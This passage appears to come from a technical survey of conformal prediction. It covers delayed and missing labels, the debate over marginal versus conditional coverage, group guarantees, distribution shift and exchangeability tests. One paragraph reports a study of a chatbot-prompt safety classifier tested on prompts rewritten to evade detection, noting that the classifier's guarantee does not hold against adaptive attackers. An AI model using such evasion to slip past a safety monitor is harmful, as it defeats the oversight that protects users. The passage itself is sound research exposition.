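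With τ = 10, the level at step 11 depends on the result at step 1, the level at step 12 on the result at step 2, and so on. In effect, ten separate copies of ACI run in rotation. Each has its own bound but uses only a tenth of the data, so the overall bound is ten times as large. With γ = 0.01, the overall bound is 0.91 after 1,000 steps, which is useless, and 0.091 after 10,000.

A single shared level does better in the worst case than separate copies. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates one level whenever a label arrives and discards labels more than D rounds late. In its worst-case bound, only the terms for how far the level can overshoot its normal range grow in proportion to D. For ACI with a delay of ten steps and a starting level of 0.1, the same argument gives a bound of 19 misses beyond the target, compared with about 110 for ten separate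 copies.

*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out that a program using the shared level can keep correcting an error it has already fixed, because it makes several predictions before the effect of an update can be measured. Following every prediction until its label arrives can also take too much storage or monitoring, so *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) designs the prediction sets together with a rule for which predictions to follow and for how long.

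The effect of a delay depends on how long old errors remain informative. In simulations by El Halabi and Brandt, delays of up to 40 steps made no difference when errors were independent. When successive errors were correlated, ACI could use the correlation to give better intervals, but this advantage largely disappeared once the delay was about as long as the correlation lasted. After abrupt shifts, longer delays generally led to deeper drops in coverage.

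### Missing and selectively revealed labels

Some labels never arrive. If we know the probability p(t) of seeing the label at step t, the program can update only when a label arrives and divide the step size by p(t). *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) uses this rule for robots that learn from an expert who only sometimes gives feedback. The average update is the same as in ordinary ACI, because the larger steps make up for the missing ones. But if only one label in ten arrives and γ = 0.01, each observed miss lowers the level by 0.09, which carries the same risk of infinite sets as a large step size.

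Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, extend the approach to include prior knowledge about the scores. Their guarantee holds only on average over which labels arrive, and it weakens as the smallest probability of receiving a label, p(t), falls. They tested the method by using radio signal strength to locate devices in three buildings, where labels arrived with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%. Over 2,400 cases, the error rate approached the 10% target.

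The problem is more serious when errors are less likely to be labeled than correct predictions. Suppose a clinic confirms every correct diagnosis but discovers only half of its misses, because some patients with an overlooked melanoma never return. If the program updates only on the cases with known outcomes, the error rate in its records approaches the intended 10%, while the rate among all patients approaches 18%.

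Missing labels are less of a problem if a label is missing only when the set failed to include it. For example, a clerk choosing a product code from a shortlist either picks the right one, which reveals the label, or rejects the whole list, which shows that the set missed. The threshold rule uses only whether each set was a hit or a miss, so its long-run bound still holds. ACI also needs a record of past scores, and the largest ones would be missing from it. Earlier methods for this kind of feedback assumed independent draws from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption.

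Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, consider a harder case, in which the program either makes a prediction or asks for the label, but never both. For example, an automatic monitor might classify most chatbot requests itself and pass a few to a person. The program therefore gets no feedback on whether the sets it issues are right. It asks for labels at random steps, works out how each threshold on a list would have done on those cases, and increasingly favours the thresholds that did well.

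Over T steps, the program asks for a label in a share T^(−1/3) of them. With m thresholds to choose from, expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln m) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where the user chooses β and each request for a label counts as a miss. With 32 thresholds and β = 0.9, this guarantees only 68% coverage over 10,000 steps, with about 460 labels. Over a million steps it guarantees 85%, with about 10,000 labels.

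Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts chatbot prompts into one safe and 13 risky categories. The classifier was right on 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of prompts rewritten to evade detection. Coverage stayed above the guaranteed level on both. ACI, which used every label, gave smaller sets at similar coverage, but the difference was modest given that the new method used only about 5% of the labels. The guarantee requires the sequence of prompts to be fixed in advance, so it does not cover attackers who change their prompts after seeing which ones get through.

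## Whether an average guarantee helps with a single case

Long-run coverage and marginal coverage are both averages, but a doctor has to decide about one patient at a time. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Even if 95% of such predictions are right, the predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as those patients are rare enough.

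Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in a series of blog posts in 2024 that marginal guarantees are a poor basis for decisions. Jessica Hullman (2024) summarises the posts and replies to them in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* Recht mainly objects that people want coverage for the input in front of them, which no method can promise without assumptions about the data. Acting on a prediction also changes the data, so later cases may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Recht also writes that "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct" if people can correct a bad decision.

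Recht also objects that researchers care about coverage and neglect the width of the prediction set, even though a method can guarantee 95% coverage after seeing only two cases. With so few cases, the split conformal rule does this by returning every possible answer.

Recht has since extended the criticism to error bars in general, in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (2026). Recht grants that a rain forecast can help someone decide whether to take an umbrella, but doubts that an interval for economic growth changes any policy. Recht thinks people instead want a plan for recovering if the forecast fails.

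### Replies to Recht

Hullman accepts these limitations but not the conclusion. She thinks the value of a prediction set depends on the decision and on what the person would otherwise see. A hurried doctor who sees several diagnoses may notice one they had overlooked, and a long list signals that the prediction is uncertain. The extra diagnoses could also distract the doctor, so Hullman wants to test the effect.

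How much the chance to correct errors matters depends on what a correction costs. Suppose the likeliest diagnosis is right with probability p, a test that settles the question costs t, and starting with the wrong treatment costs r more than starting with the right one. Testing first is worthwhile if

t < (1 − p)r.

If the wrong treatment is a cream that the patient can exchange a week later, r is small and Recht is right that the uncertainty hardly matters. If the mistake is a missed melanoma and r is 100 times t, the doctor should test whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. Uncertainty matters much more in that case, but the doctor can't learn from a 90% prediction set whether this patient's chance of error is above 1%. Serious mistakes therefore weaken Recht's argument about correcting errors and strengthen the argument about single cases.

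Andrew Gelman, in a comment on Hullman's post, gives an example in which a point prediction discards too much information. A forecaster expects a candidate to get 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The point prediction is that the candidate loses, but assuming a normal distribution, the candidate has a 37% chance of winning.

John Cherian's *On conformal prediction* responds to Recht's narrower objection that the guarantee averages over calibration sets. Cherian suggests thinking of the conformal rule as a bias correction. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, using the 91st smallest score instead of the 90th raises average coverage by only about 1 percentage point, a third of the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets. As the number of calibration cases, n, grows, the correction shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard deviation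 shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Cherian concludes that most of the method's value comes from a good score and from keeping calibration cases out of training.

By this argument, the exact finite-sample guarantee matters mainly for small calibration sets and very high targets, and collecting a few hundred more cases would address Recht's worry about the calibration set. More cases alone do not solve the problem of the single input, which Cherian leaves for a later post.

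### Individuals and averages

The argument is older than machine learning. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, we cannot conclude that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought that person was certain either to reoffend or not to, and that someone who knew all the causes could say which. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied to arguments of this kind that if every patient were unique, doctors could not learn from earlier patients.

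In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules and found that the rules did at least as well. A later review of 136 such comparisons found rules clearly better in 46% and clinicians clearly better in fewer than 6%. Recht thinks the scoring method almost guarantees this result. Suppose a judge averages the scores of predictions over many people, and everyone with the same recorded features must get the same prediction. The best prediction for them then depends only on the scoring rule and the share of them who have the outcome. A statistical rule estimates that share. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A clinician who notices the leg will predict better than the rule that evening, but one better prediction barely changes an average over many people.

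Recht concludes that people affected by a decision care more about their own outcome than about the average. That is true, but a patient who knows nothing relevant beyond the recorded features has no better guide than the frequency among similar patients. Marginal coverage doesn't help this patient because it also averages over dissimilar patients. Conditional coverage is still an average, but only over patients with the same features, and it could change if the clinic recorded another feature.

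Cherian asks whether conditional coverage is the right goal when the input determines the answer, as a photograph's pixels may determine its label. Once the calibration set fixes the threshold, the prediction set for that photograph either contains the label or does not. A 90% probability for this photograph can then refer only to the choice of calibration set.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

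The strict requirement is

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution of the data and almost every input x. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that a method can meet it only by giving useless intervals. In the version that Barber and colleagues state, if no single input value has positive probability, the expected length of the interval is infinite at almost every input. This is true even when the actual data are well behaved, because the method must also be ready for data that are not.

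To see why, suppose a clinic has 1,000 labelled patients and a 90% target, and take a region around some input so small that it contains one patient in a million. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the labelled patients is in it. Two possible worlds could differ only inside this region. In one, patients there have much the same answers as patients nearby. In the other, their answers are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a huge number M.

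The labelled data will almost always look the same in both worlds, so the method will almost always return the same interval. In the second world, the interval contains the answer 90% of the time only if it covers, on average, 90% of the range from 0 to M. Its average length must therefore be close to 0.9M in the first world too. Since M can be arbitrarily large, the average length is infinite.

Duchi (2025) sharpens this result in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, showing that the set is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. No method can therefore avoid infinitely long sets more often than the useless rule that ignores the input and returns either every answer or none.

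The proof fails if the same input keeps recurring. For example, a clinic that records only sex and blood group can calibrate on earlier patients with the same combination. The proof also fails if the relation between input and answer changes gradually from one input to the next, because similar patients are then informative. Several methods then approach conditional coverage as the number of cases grows, but a guarantee for 1,000 cases requires an assumption about how gradual the change is. Bayesian prediction likewise relies on an assumed model for its probability in a single case.

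### Coverage for every large group

A patient might accept a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Barber and colleagues show that 99.5% marginal coverage achieves this. Even if all the misses, at most 0.5% of patients, fall in one group that makes up 10% of the population, the error rate in that group is at most 5%. In general, marginal coverage of 1 − αδ is enough to guarantee an error rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population.

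They then prove that, with continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of forming. When no input occurs twice, we can't rule out from the data that the inputs determine exactly which patients a method will miss. If it misses 5% of all patients, then those patients and an equal number of others form a group that makes up 10% of the population and has only 50% coverage.

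The table shows the cost when the answers have normal noise with a known standard deviation.

| Guarantee | Marginal coverage needed | Interval length, in standard deviations | Fewest calibration cases for a finite split conformal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on average | 95% | 3.9 | 19 |
| 95% in every group of at least 10% | 99.5% | 5.6 | 199 |
| 95% in every group of at least 1% | 99.95% | 7.0 | 1,999 |

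For groups of 10%, the interval is 43% longer, which some users might accept. But normal noise is a favourable case because very large errors are rare. With a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with two degrees of freedom), the interval would be 3.3 times as long. The theorem also allows a method to sometimes return an empty set in exchange for longer intervals otherwise, but this does not reduce the average length in these examples.

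### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

Guarantees for groups of patients become practical when the clinic defines the groups before it calibrates. If the groups don't overlap, the clinic can run the conformal rule separately in each, and the rank argument holds within every group. Each group needs its own calibration cases. About 100 would keep the standard deviation of its coverage near 3 percentage points at a 90% target. A random sample would need about 10,000 patients to include 100 from a group that makes up 1% of patients.

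Archambault (2026), in *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction*, set a separate threshold for each anatomical region in a model that predicts radiation doses for patients with head and neck cancer. This gave each region its own guarantee and, in some regions, narrower intervals. Archambault also made the guarantee apply to whole patients instead of individual voxels, which are small cubes of tissue. If a patient's nonconformity score is the largest score of any voxel, the intervals contain the true dose in all of that patient's voxels at once with the stated probability. These intervals were conservative, but a looser version that lets a fixed share of a patient's voxels fall outside gave narrower ones.

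A clinic can also group cases by the correct diagnosis. To decide whether melanoma belongs in a patient's set, the program compares the patient's melanoma score only with the scores of calibration patients who had melanoma. On average, at least 90% of future melanoma patients will then have melanoma in their sets. Hullman points out that Recht seems to overlook such methods. But the methods don't give the probability that a patient has melanoma given their photograph.

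Overlapping groups are harder, because one patient may belong to several, such as women, smokers and people over 70. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every group that has enough calibration cases, then give each patient the largest threshold among the groups that include them. This guarantees coverage for any collection of groups, as long as each makes up at least a share δ of the population, but the intervals are useful only if the collection is fairly simple.

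The VC dimension measures how complex a collection of groups is. It is the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If it is far below δn/(ln n)², the intervals are close to the best of their type. If it is at least 2n + 2 for almost every choice of points, a guarantee for these groups that holds for all exchangeable data requires intervals as wide as a guarantee for every large group.

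Groups of similar patients can be defined as everyone within some distance of a given point. With d features, the VC dimension of these groups is d + 1. For ten features, δ = 0.1 and 10,000 calibration cases, the dimension is 11 and δn/(ln n)² is about 12, so the theory requires many more cases, although it doesn't specify the constants. Colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels are described by 150,528 numbers, so the negative result applies to any calibration set of up to about 75,000 images.

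Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, presented joint work with Isaac Gibbs and Cherian on a more flexible approach. The user chooses d functions of the input, such as one that equals 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, and the threshold is a weighted sum of them:

q(x) = β₁f₁(x) + … + β_d f_d(x).

For each candidate answer, the program adds the new case to the calibration set as if that answer were right. It then chooses the weights β by quantile regression, which minimises pinball loss, a penalty that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. The program keeps the candidate if its score is no higher than q(x).

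At the best weights, raising the threshold slightly in proportion to any non-negative weighted sum f of the chosen functions cannot reduce the total penalty. This implies that, over all n + 1 cases, the sum of f(Xᵢ) times (hitᵢ − (1 − α)) is at least zero, where hitᵢ is 1 if case i scores at or below its threshold and 0 otherwise. When the candidate is the right answer, all n + 1 cases are exchangeable, so the new one satisfies the same inequality on average:

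E[f(X)(hit − (1 − α))] ≥ 0.

If f is 1 for smokers and 0 for others, the guarantee is that coverage among smokers is at least 1 − α. If f is a density ratio, the guarantee applies to a population with a different mix of inputs. If the only function is a constant, the method reduces to the split conformal rule.

Using more functions requires more calibration cases. When scores are continuous, a threshold fitted with d functions typically passes exactly through at most d of the scores. With n calibration cases, this means that coverage in a group with share p exceeds the target by at most d/((n + 1)p). For 20 functions, 1,000 calibration cases and a group with a 10% share, the limit is 20 percentage points, so a 90% target still allows sets so large that they always contain the correct answer. With 10,000 calibration cases, the limit is 2 points.

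A version that needs less computation fits the quantile regression once, using only the calibration cases. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* shows that this is minimax optimal for group coverage, meaning that no method has a substantially better worst-case guarantee. Users of either version still have to choose the functions, and Hullman's post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) stresses that users of the Gibbs method must select ones that include the shifts they care about. A patient in a group that nobody listed has only the average guarantee.

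### How people use prediction sets

Few experiments have tested whether prediction sets improve decisions. In a comment under Hullman's first post, researchers describe their preregistered randomised trial, in which people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw sets of a fixed size with the same coverage guarantee. The more likely explanation is that conformal sets are short for easy cases and long for hard ones, so people can learn from a set's length how hard the case in front of them is. The guarantee cannot explain the difference, because both groups had the same one. The result therefore supports Hullman's view that sets can help, but not the view that they help because of the guarantee.

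Hullman (2024), in *conformal prediction and people*, reports an experiment in which people labelled photographs. Some saw no predictions. Others saw a vision model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95% target. On ordinary photographs, the sets offered little advantage over the other displays and reduced accuracy for some types of image. The sets averaged 11 labels for easy photographs and 30 for hard ones.

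On altered photographs unlike the training data, people who saw conformal sets were slightly more accurate than those who saw the top answer or the top ten, even though the sets averaged 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. But the sets contained the right label for 95% of the altered images, compared with 83% for the top ten and 70% for the top answer. The gain may therefore come from showing the right label more often, not from the conformal method itself. Hullman also notes that the alterations hardly reduced the sets' coverage, so the experiment does not show what happens when people rely on a guarantee that has failed.

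Hullman, Wu, Xie, Guo and Gelman (2025) use decision theory to compare the ideal use of calibrated probabilities with the strategies available to someone who sees only a prediction set. They find no clear link between coverage and a decision maker's goals.

One difficulty is that a court can apply its own weights to probabilities but not to a bare list of possible offences. A comment under Hullman's post on the experiment gives the example of a court comparing two people on probation. The first has a 10% chance of committing a violent offence and an 80% chance of committing a non-violent one, while the second has chances of 20% and 5%. If the court counts a violent offence as five times as bad as a non-violent one, the first person poses the greater risk, with a score of 1.3 against 1.05. If it counts a violent offence as ten times as bad, the second person does, with 2.05 against 1.8.

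### What would settle the dispute

Both sides accept the impossibility theorems, so further proofs about marginal coverage won't settle their disagreement, but a trial with doctors making real decisions could. It would randomly assign the doctors to see the top answer alone, calibrated probabilities, conformal sets, or lists that match those sets in length and vary with difficulty but carry no guarantee. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the guarantee adds anything.

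Such a trial would need to measure accuracy and the consequences of wrong decisions, including later corrections. The results would favour Recht if doctors given only the top answer did as well as those given conformal sets because they caught their mistakes in time, and Hullman if the sets reduced harmful mistakes that follow-up did not catch. Repeating the trial at a hospital where coverage had dropped would show whether a false guarantee does harm.

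Researchers would also have to check coverage in the groups that matter to patients. They would need about 70 labelled cases from a group to have an 80% chance of detecting that its coverage is 80% instead of 90%, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. This is feasible for a few named groups but not for every combination of age, skin tone and medical history. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) call evaluating conditional coverage one of the most persistent challenges in judging whether predictive systems are reliable.

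## What can be guaranteed when the data distribution changes

A hospital can check coverage only on patients it has already seen, and later patients may differ. In the kidney-disease study described earlier, coverage fell sharply when the models moved to another hospital. The guarantees that a method can still provide after such a change depend on what its users know about the change.

### When the density ratio is known

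Covariate shift changes only which inputs occur. The density ratio w(x) is how many times more common input x is in deployment than in the calibration set. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that weighting the calibration scores by this ratio restores marginal coverage. For a new input x, calibration case i gets the weight

pᵢ(x) = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

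and the new case gets w(x) divided by the same total. The threshold q(x) is the smallest calibration score for which the cases scoring at or below it have a combined weight of at least 1 − α. If no score qualifies, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every answer.

The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we see all n + 1 cases without knowing which one is new. The probability that case i is new is proportional to its ratio w(Xᵢ), so an input with a ratio of 4 is four times as likely to be the new one as an input with a ratio of 1. If all the ratios are equal, each case has probability 1/(n + 1), as before. Since the new case's score is unknown, the rule treats it as infinite, which can only raise the threshold.

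Suppose a skin clinic calibrates on 80 old patients and 20 young ones, then opens a branch where 80% of patients are young. If only the age mix has changed, the ratio is 4 for young patients and 0.25 for old ones. Suppose also that the nine highest scores all belong to young patients. With a 90% target, the ordinary rule uses the 91st smallest of the 100 scores as its cutoff. It misses nine of the 20 young patients and none of the old ones, so coverage at the new branch would be about 64%.

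In the weighted rule, the calibration ratios add up to 100, and a new young patient brings the total to 104. The ratios for scores up to the threshold must add up to at least 93.6. Leaving out the highest score reduces the calibration total from 100 to 96, but leaving out the next one as well reduces it to 92, which is too low. The threshold is therefore the second-highest score, and the rule misses only one of the 20 young patients. If the new patient is old, the total is 100.25 and the threshold is the third-highest score.

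The price is that a few patients now determine the threshold. A common formula for the effective sample size is

n̂ = (Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)²,

which gives 100²/325, or about 31. The clinic's 100 patients are worth about as much as 31 from the new branch.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, after making some inputs more common in the test data. With a 90% target, average coverage over 5,000 random splits was 82.2% for the ordinary rule and 90.8% for the weighted one. Weighting made coverage vary more between splits, but no more than it did for the ordinary rule on unshifted data with n̂ calibration cases.

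### When the ratio is an estimate

In practice, users rarely know the density ratio. They can estimate it without any new labels by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives input x a probability p̂(x) of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is

ŵ(x) = p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)),

up to a constant factor that cancels in the weights. In the wing experiment, coverage was 91.0% whether Tibshirani and colleagues used logistic regression or random forests, although random forests sometimes gave much longer intervals. This was a favourable test, because there were only five input variables and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

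Estimating a ratio for photographs or genetic data is much harder, but Tibshirani and colleagues describe a case where this is unnecessary. If only the mix of ancestries has changed, and people of the same ancestry have the same distribution of genetic measurements as before, the ratio for ancestry alone is enough. The clinic's age weights rely on the same reasoning.

Errors in the ratio can reduce coverage. Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès showed that the loss of marginal coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the ratio (cited in Pournaderi, 2026, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*). If the estimates are off by 0.2 on average, coverage falls by at most 10 percentage points. The loss can be much smaller, because only errors related to the scores matter. For example, misjudging the share of left-handed patients does no harm if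 the program's scores have the same distribution for left-handed and right-handed people.

Doubly robust methods add a second model, which predicts from the input how likely the score is to fall below a given threshold. Their coverage error depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors, so it is small if either model is accurate. But the guarantees Pournaderi cites for these methods are only asymptotic.

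### Coverage for one calibration set under shift

Even with the exact ratio, the weighted rule guarantees only marginal coverage. In Pournaderi's simulations, about half of the calibration sets gave coverage below the target. A user can get a training-conditional guarantee by setting a higher coverage target, and Pournaderi works out how much higher it must be.

Suppose a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of the deployment population, while everything else stays the same. The ratio of deployment frequency to calibration frequency is then about 21 in this group and 0.99 elsewhere. Earlier guarantees depended on the largest ratio, as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi shows that the main term depends instead on the average ratio among the fraction α of deployment cases with the highest ratios. For a 95% target, α is 5%. This top 5% includes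 the whole rare group and many ordinary cases, so the average is only 5.2.

With 10,000 calibration cases, Pournaderi's formula gives a target coverage of 96.2% to ensure at least 95% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. Using only the largest ratio would raise the target to 97.5%.

For large n, the effective sample size n̂ is about n divided by the average squared ratio in the calibration population, which is 1.2 in this example. Pournaderi also gives n̂ a firmer basis by proving that, up to a constant factor, no rule that uses one threshold for everybody can guarantee steadier coverage across all score distributions than n̂ ordinary cases would give. The weighted rule comes close to this limit when scores are unrelated to the ratio. It does worse when the highest scores are concentrated in the group that has become more common. This is probably common, since models tend to do badly on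 inputs that were rare in training.

These calculations require the ratio and its largest possible value. Other quantities, such as the average squared ratio, can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, but a sample of 10,000 from the calibration population would contain only about five members of the rare group.

### Label shift

Under label shift, the weights depend on the answer instead of the input. Each calibration case's weight is the frequency of its answer in the new data divided by that answer's frequency in the old data. Each candidate answer for the new case gets a weight in the same way. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this version to Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas.

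Users can estimate the new frequencies without new labels. Suppose a program flags 80% of patients with scabies and 10% of other patients, and that 10% of calibration patients had scabies. If it now flags 31% of patients, the new share π must satisfy

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.31,

so π = 30%. Scabies cases then get a weight of 3, and other cases a weight of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78.

With more than two answers, this becomes a system of linear equations. University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 13* (2024) describes how to account for sampling error by putting a confidence interval around each measured frequency, solving the equations with these intervals, and calibrating with the least favourable weights in the resulting ranges. This gives a finite-sample guarantee for most calibration sets. Under covariate shift, comparable intervals for the ratio require heuristics. The label-shift method cannot determine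 the weights if the program flags the same share of patients with and without scabies, and it gives wrong weights if the appearance of the rash itself has changed.

### When only the size of the change is known

A weaker guarantee is possible for any kind of shift, including conditional shift, if one can bound its size. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Once calibration has fixed the threshold, "the set contains the right answer" is such an event. If the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is at most ρ, the probability of this event changes by at most ρ, so

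P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − ρ.

Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, use this argument for a program that decides when to stop searching for a better solution to a planning problem. With a 90% target and a distance of 0.05, coverage is at least 85%. A user who wants 90% after such a shift can calibrate for 95%.

The bound can be very pessimistic because it allows for every case that has become more common to be a miss. At the skin clinic's new branch, the share of young patients rises from 20% to 80%, so the distance is 0.6 and the bound guarantees only 30% coverage, whereas coverage in the example is about 64%. The weighted rule, which uses the direction of the shift as well as its size, guarantees 90%.

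When data change gradually, recent cases are more relevant than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let users give each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and give the new case a weight of 1. The weights must be fixed in advance and not depend on the data. The rule then finds a weighted threshold as before. Its coverage is at least

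1 − α − Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where Z is the whole sequence of cases, Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped, and d is the total variation distance.

The formula follows from the swap. By definition, the cases with scores above the weighted threshold have at most a share α of the total weight, so a case picked at random according to the weights would be a miss with probability at most α. Swapping the new case with case i changes this probability by at most d(Z, Zⁱ). If the data are exchangeable, no swap changes the distribution, and the guarantee is the usual 1 − α for any fixed weights.

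For independent cases, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose a company has one labelled case for each of the last 1,000 days, and the distribution moves by at most 0.001 a day. The guarantees for a 90% target are as follows.

| Weight of a case relative to the next day's | Effective sample size | Guaranteed coverage |
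|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,000 | 23% |
| 2% lower | 99 | 81% |
| 5% lower | 39 | 86% |

Giving old cases smaller weights improves the guarantee but reduces the effective sample size. If the weights fall by more than 10% a day, the new case has over a tenth of the total weight and the interval becomes infinite. Barber and colleagues leave the best choice of weights as an open question.

They also show that the distance between the scores can replace the distance between the full cases. This can help a lot, because a change in features the model ignores may not affect the scores. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted method stayed close to it.

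The formula only limits how far coverage can fall. If the noise in the answers shrinks over time, old cases make the intervals too wide rather than too narrow. Users can't tell in advance which will happen without knowing more about how the data is changing.

### Sets that allow for the worst case

The correction depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) build prediction sets with nearly the right finite-sample coverage for every distribution within a chosen f-divergence of the calibration distribution. An f-divergence measures how much two distributions differ by comparing how common each case is under them.

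One member of the family is the χ² divergence. Let r be how many times more common a case, meaning the input and answer together, has become. The divergence is the average of (r − 1)² over the calibration distribution. If a set misses a share m of calibration cases, then for any distribution whose divergence is at most D, the share of misses is at most

m + √(D·m(1 − m)).

With D = 0.1, sets that miss 10% of calibration cases could miss up to 19.5% after the shift. To keep the worst case at 10%, the user needs the value of m for which the formula gives 0.1, about 3.9%. Calibrating for 96.1% coverage therefore guarantees about 90% coverage under every shift of this size.

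Choosing D is the hard part. Cauchois and colleagues estimate how much the data are likely to shift and prove that their estimators are consistent, meaning they approach the right value as the amount of data grows. Such an estimate can use past variation, but a future change can be larger than any past one.

### When the system's choices change the data

Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. For example, a program that designs proteins predicts which ones will glow brightly, a laboratory makes and measures one, and the program uses the result to choose the next. Later inputs depend on earlier answers, so the cases are not independent. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) call this feedback covariate shift when the relationship between input and answer stays the same.

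Their general theorem covers every joint distribution with a density f. Given the n + 1 cases in no particular order, the probability that case i came last is

(sum of f over all orders in which case i is last) / (sum of f over all orders).

Using these probabilities as weights gives marginal coverage of at least 1 − α. But the theorem is impractical without further assumptions, because 20 calibration cases and one new case can be ordered in about 5 × 10¹⁹ ways, and a user who knew f would have little need for conformal prediction.

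Under feedback covariate shift, the calculation is feasible because the relation between input and answer is the same in every ordering of the cases and cancels out. Only the probability with which the program chose each input remains, and the program's developers know it. For the first choice, they train the model on all but one of the n + 1 cases and compute the probability that it would have selected the case left out, repeating this for each case. They then divide that probability by the probability of the same input in the original sample to get the case's weight.

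The calculation gets harder with each choice. With 32 initial cases, the fifth choice involves about 52 million orders. Prinster and colleagues therefore count only the effect of the last few choices, which makes the guarantee approximate. In simulations based on measurements of red and blue fluorescent proteins, their method with full conformal prediction kept coverage at or above the target for five rounds of design. Ordinary conformal prediction and a method that corrects only for the latest choice fell below it. With split conformal prediction and a neural network, their method also kept its coverage over ten rounds, but it occasionally returned infinite intervals. Developers can avoid these by limiting how strongly the program favours some inputs over others.

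This partly answers Recht's objection that acting on predictions changes later data. It works when a program chooses inputs with known probabilities, but not when a doctor's treatment changes the patient's outcome, because that changes the relation between input and answer.

### What no method can guarantee

All corrections for covariate shift need calibration cases that resemble the deployment inputs. If the clinic's new branch also treats children and the calibration set contains none, reweighting the adults cannot show how accurate the program is for children. The density ratio is infinite for children, so the only set guaranteed to cover the right answer for them is the one that contains every answer. If children make up 3% of patients and the clinic gives them ordinary sets, a 90% guarantee for adults guarantees only 87.3% coverage overall.

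An estimated ratio can hide this problem. Tibshirani and colleagues kept the random forest's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights, which caps the estimated ratio at 99. If the calibration weights average 1 and the target coverage is 90%, 891 or more calibration cases then always give a finite threshold, even for an input unlike any of them.

Conditional shift is worse, because it can leave the inputs unchanged. After pathologists adopt a new criterion for melanoma, the photographs look the same, so any method that uses only unlabelled photographs returns the same sets as before. Those sets could contain the right answer 90% of the time under the old criterion and never under the new one, and no test on the photographs can detect the change. To guarantee coverage, the clinic needs new labels or a reason to believe that the change is small.

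### Tests of exchangeability

When labels arrive, conformal methods can test whether the data are still exchangeable. Barber and colleagues cite Vovk's tests of this kind, as well as later work that uses them to detect sudden changes and outliers.

The test ranks each new case's score among all the scores so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1, with low numbers for high scores. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these numbers are independent and evenly spread. The test is a series of bets against this. For example, it might start with one unit of capital and multiply it by 1.5 whenever the number is below ½ and by 0.5 otherwise. Since the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, the bets make no profit on average if the data are exchangeable. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test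 runs.

If the model gets worse and 80% of the numbers fall below ½, the capital grows by about 20% per case and reaches 100 after about 25 cases. But during a long stable period it shrinks by about 13% per case, so practical versions restart the bet or spread it over many possible starting times.

A test whose scores use only the inputs can detect covariate shift but not conditional shift. A test that also uses the labels can detect both, but only after the labels arrive. A rejection doesn't show that coverage has fallen, because the scores might have fallen instead. If the test doesn't reject, there may just be too few cases.

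### Calibrating on a model's own answers

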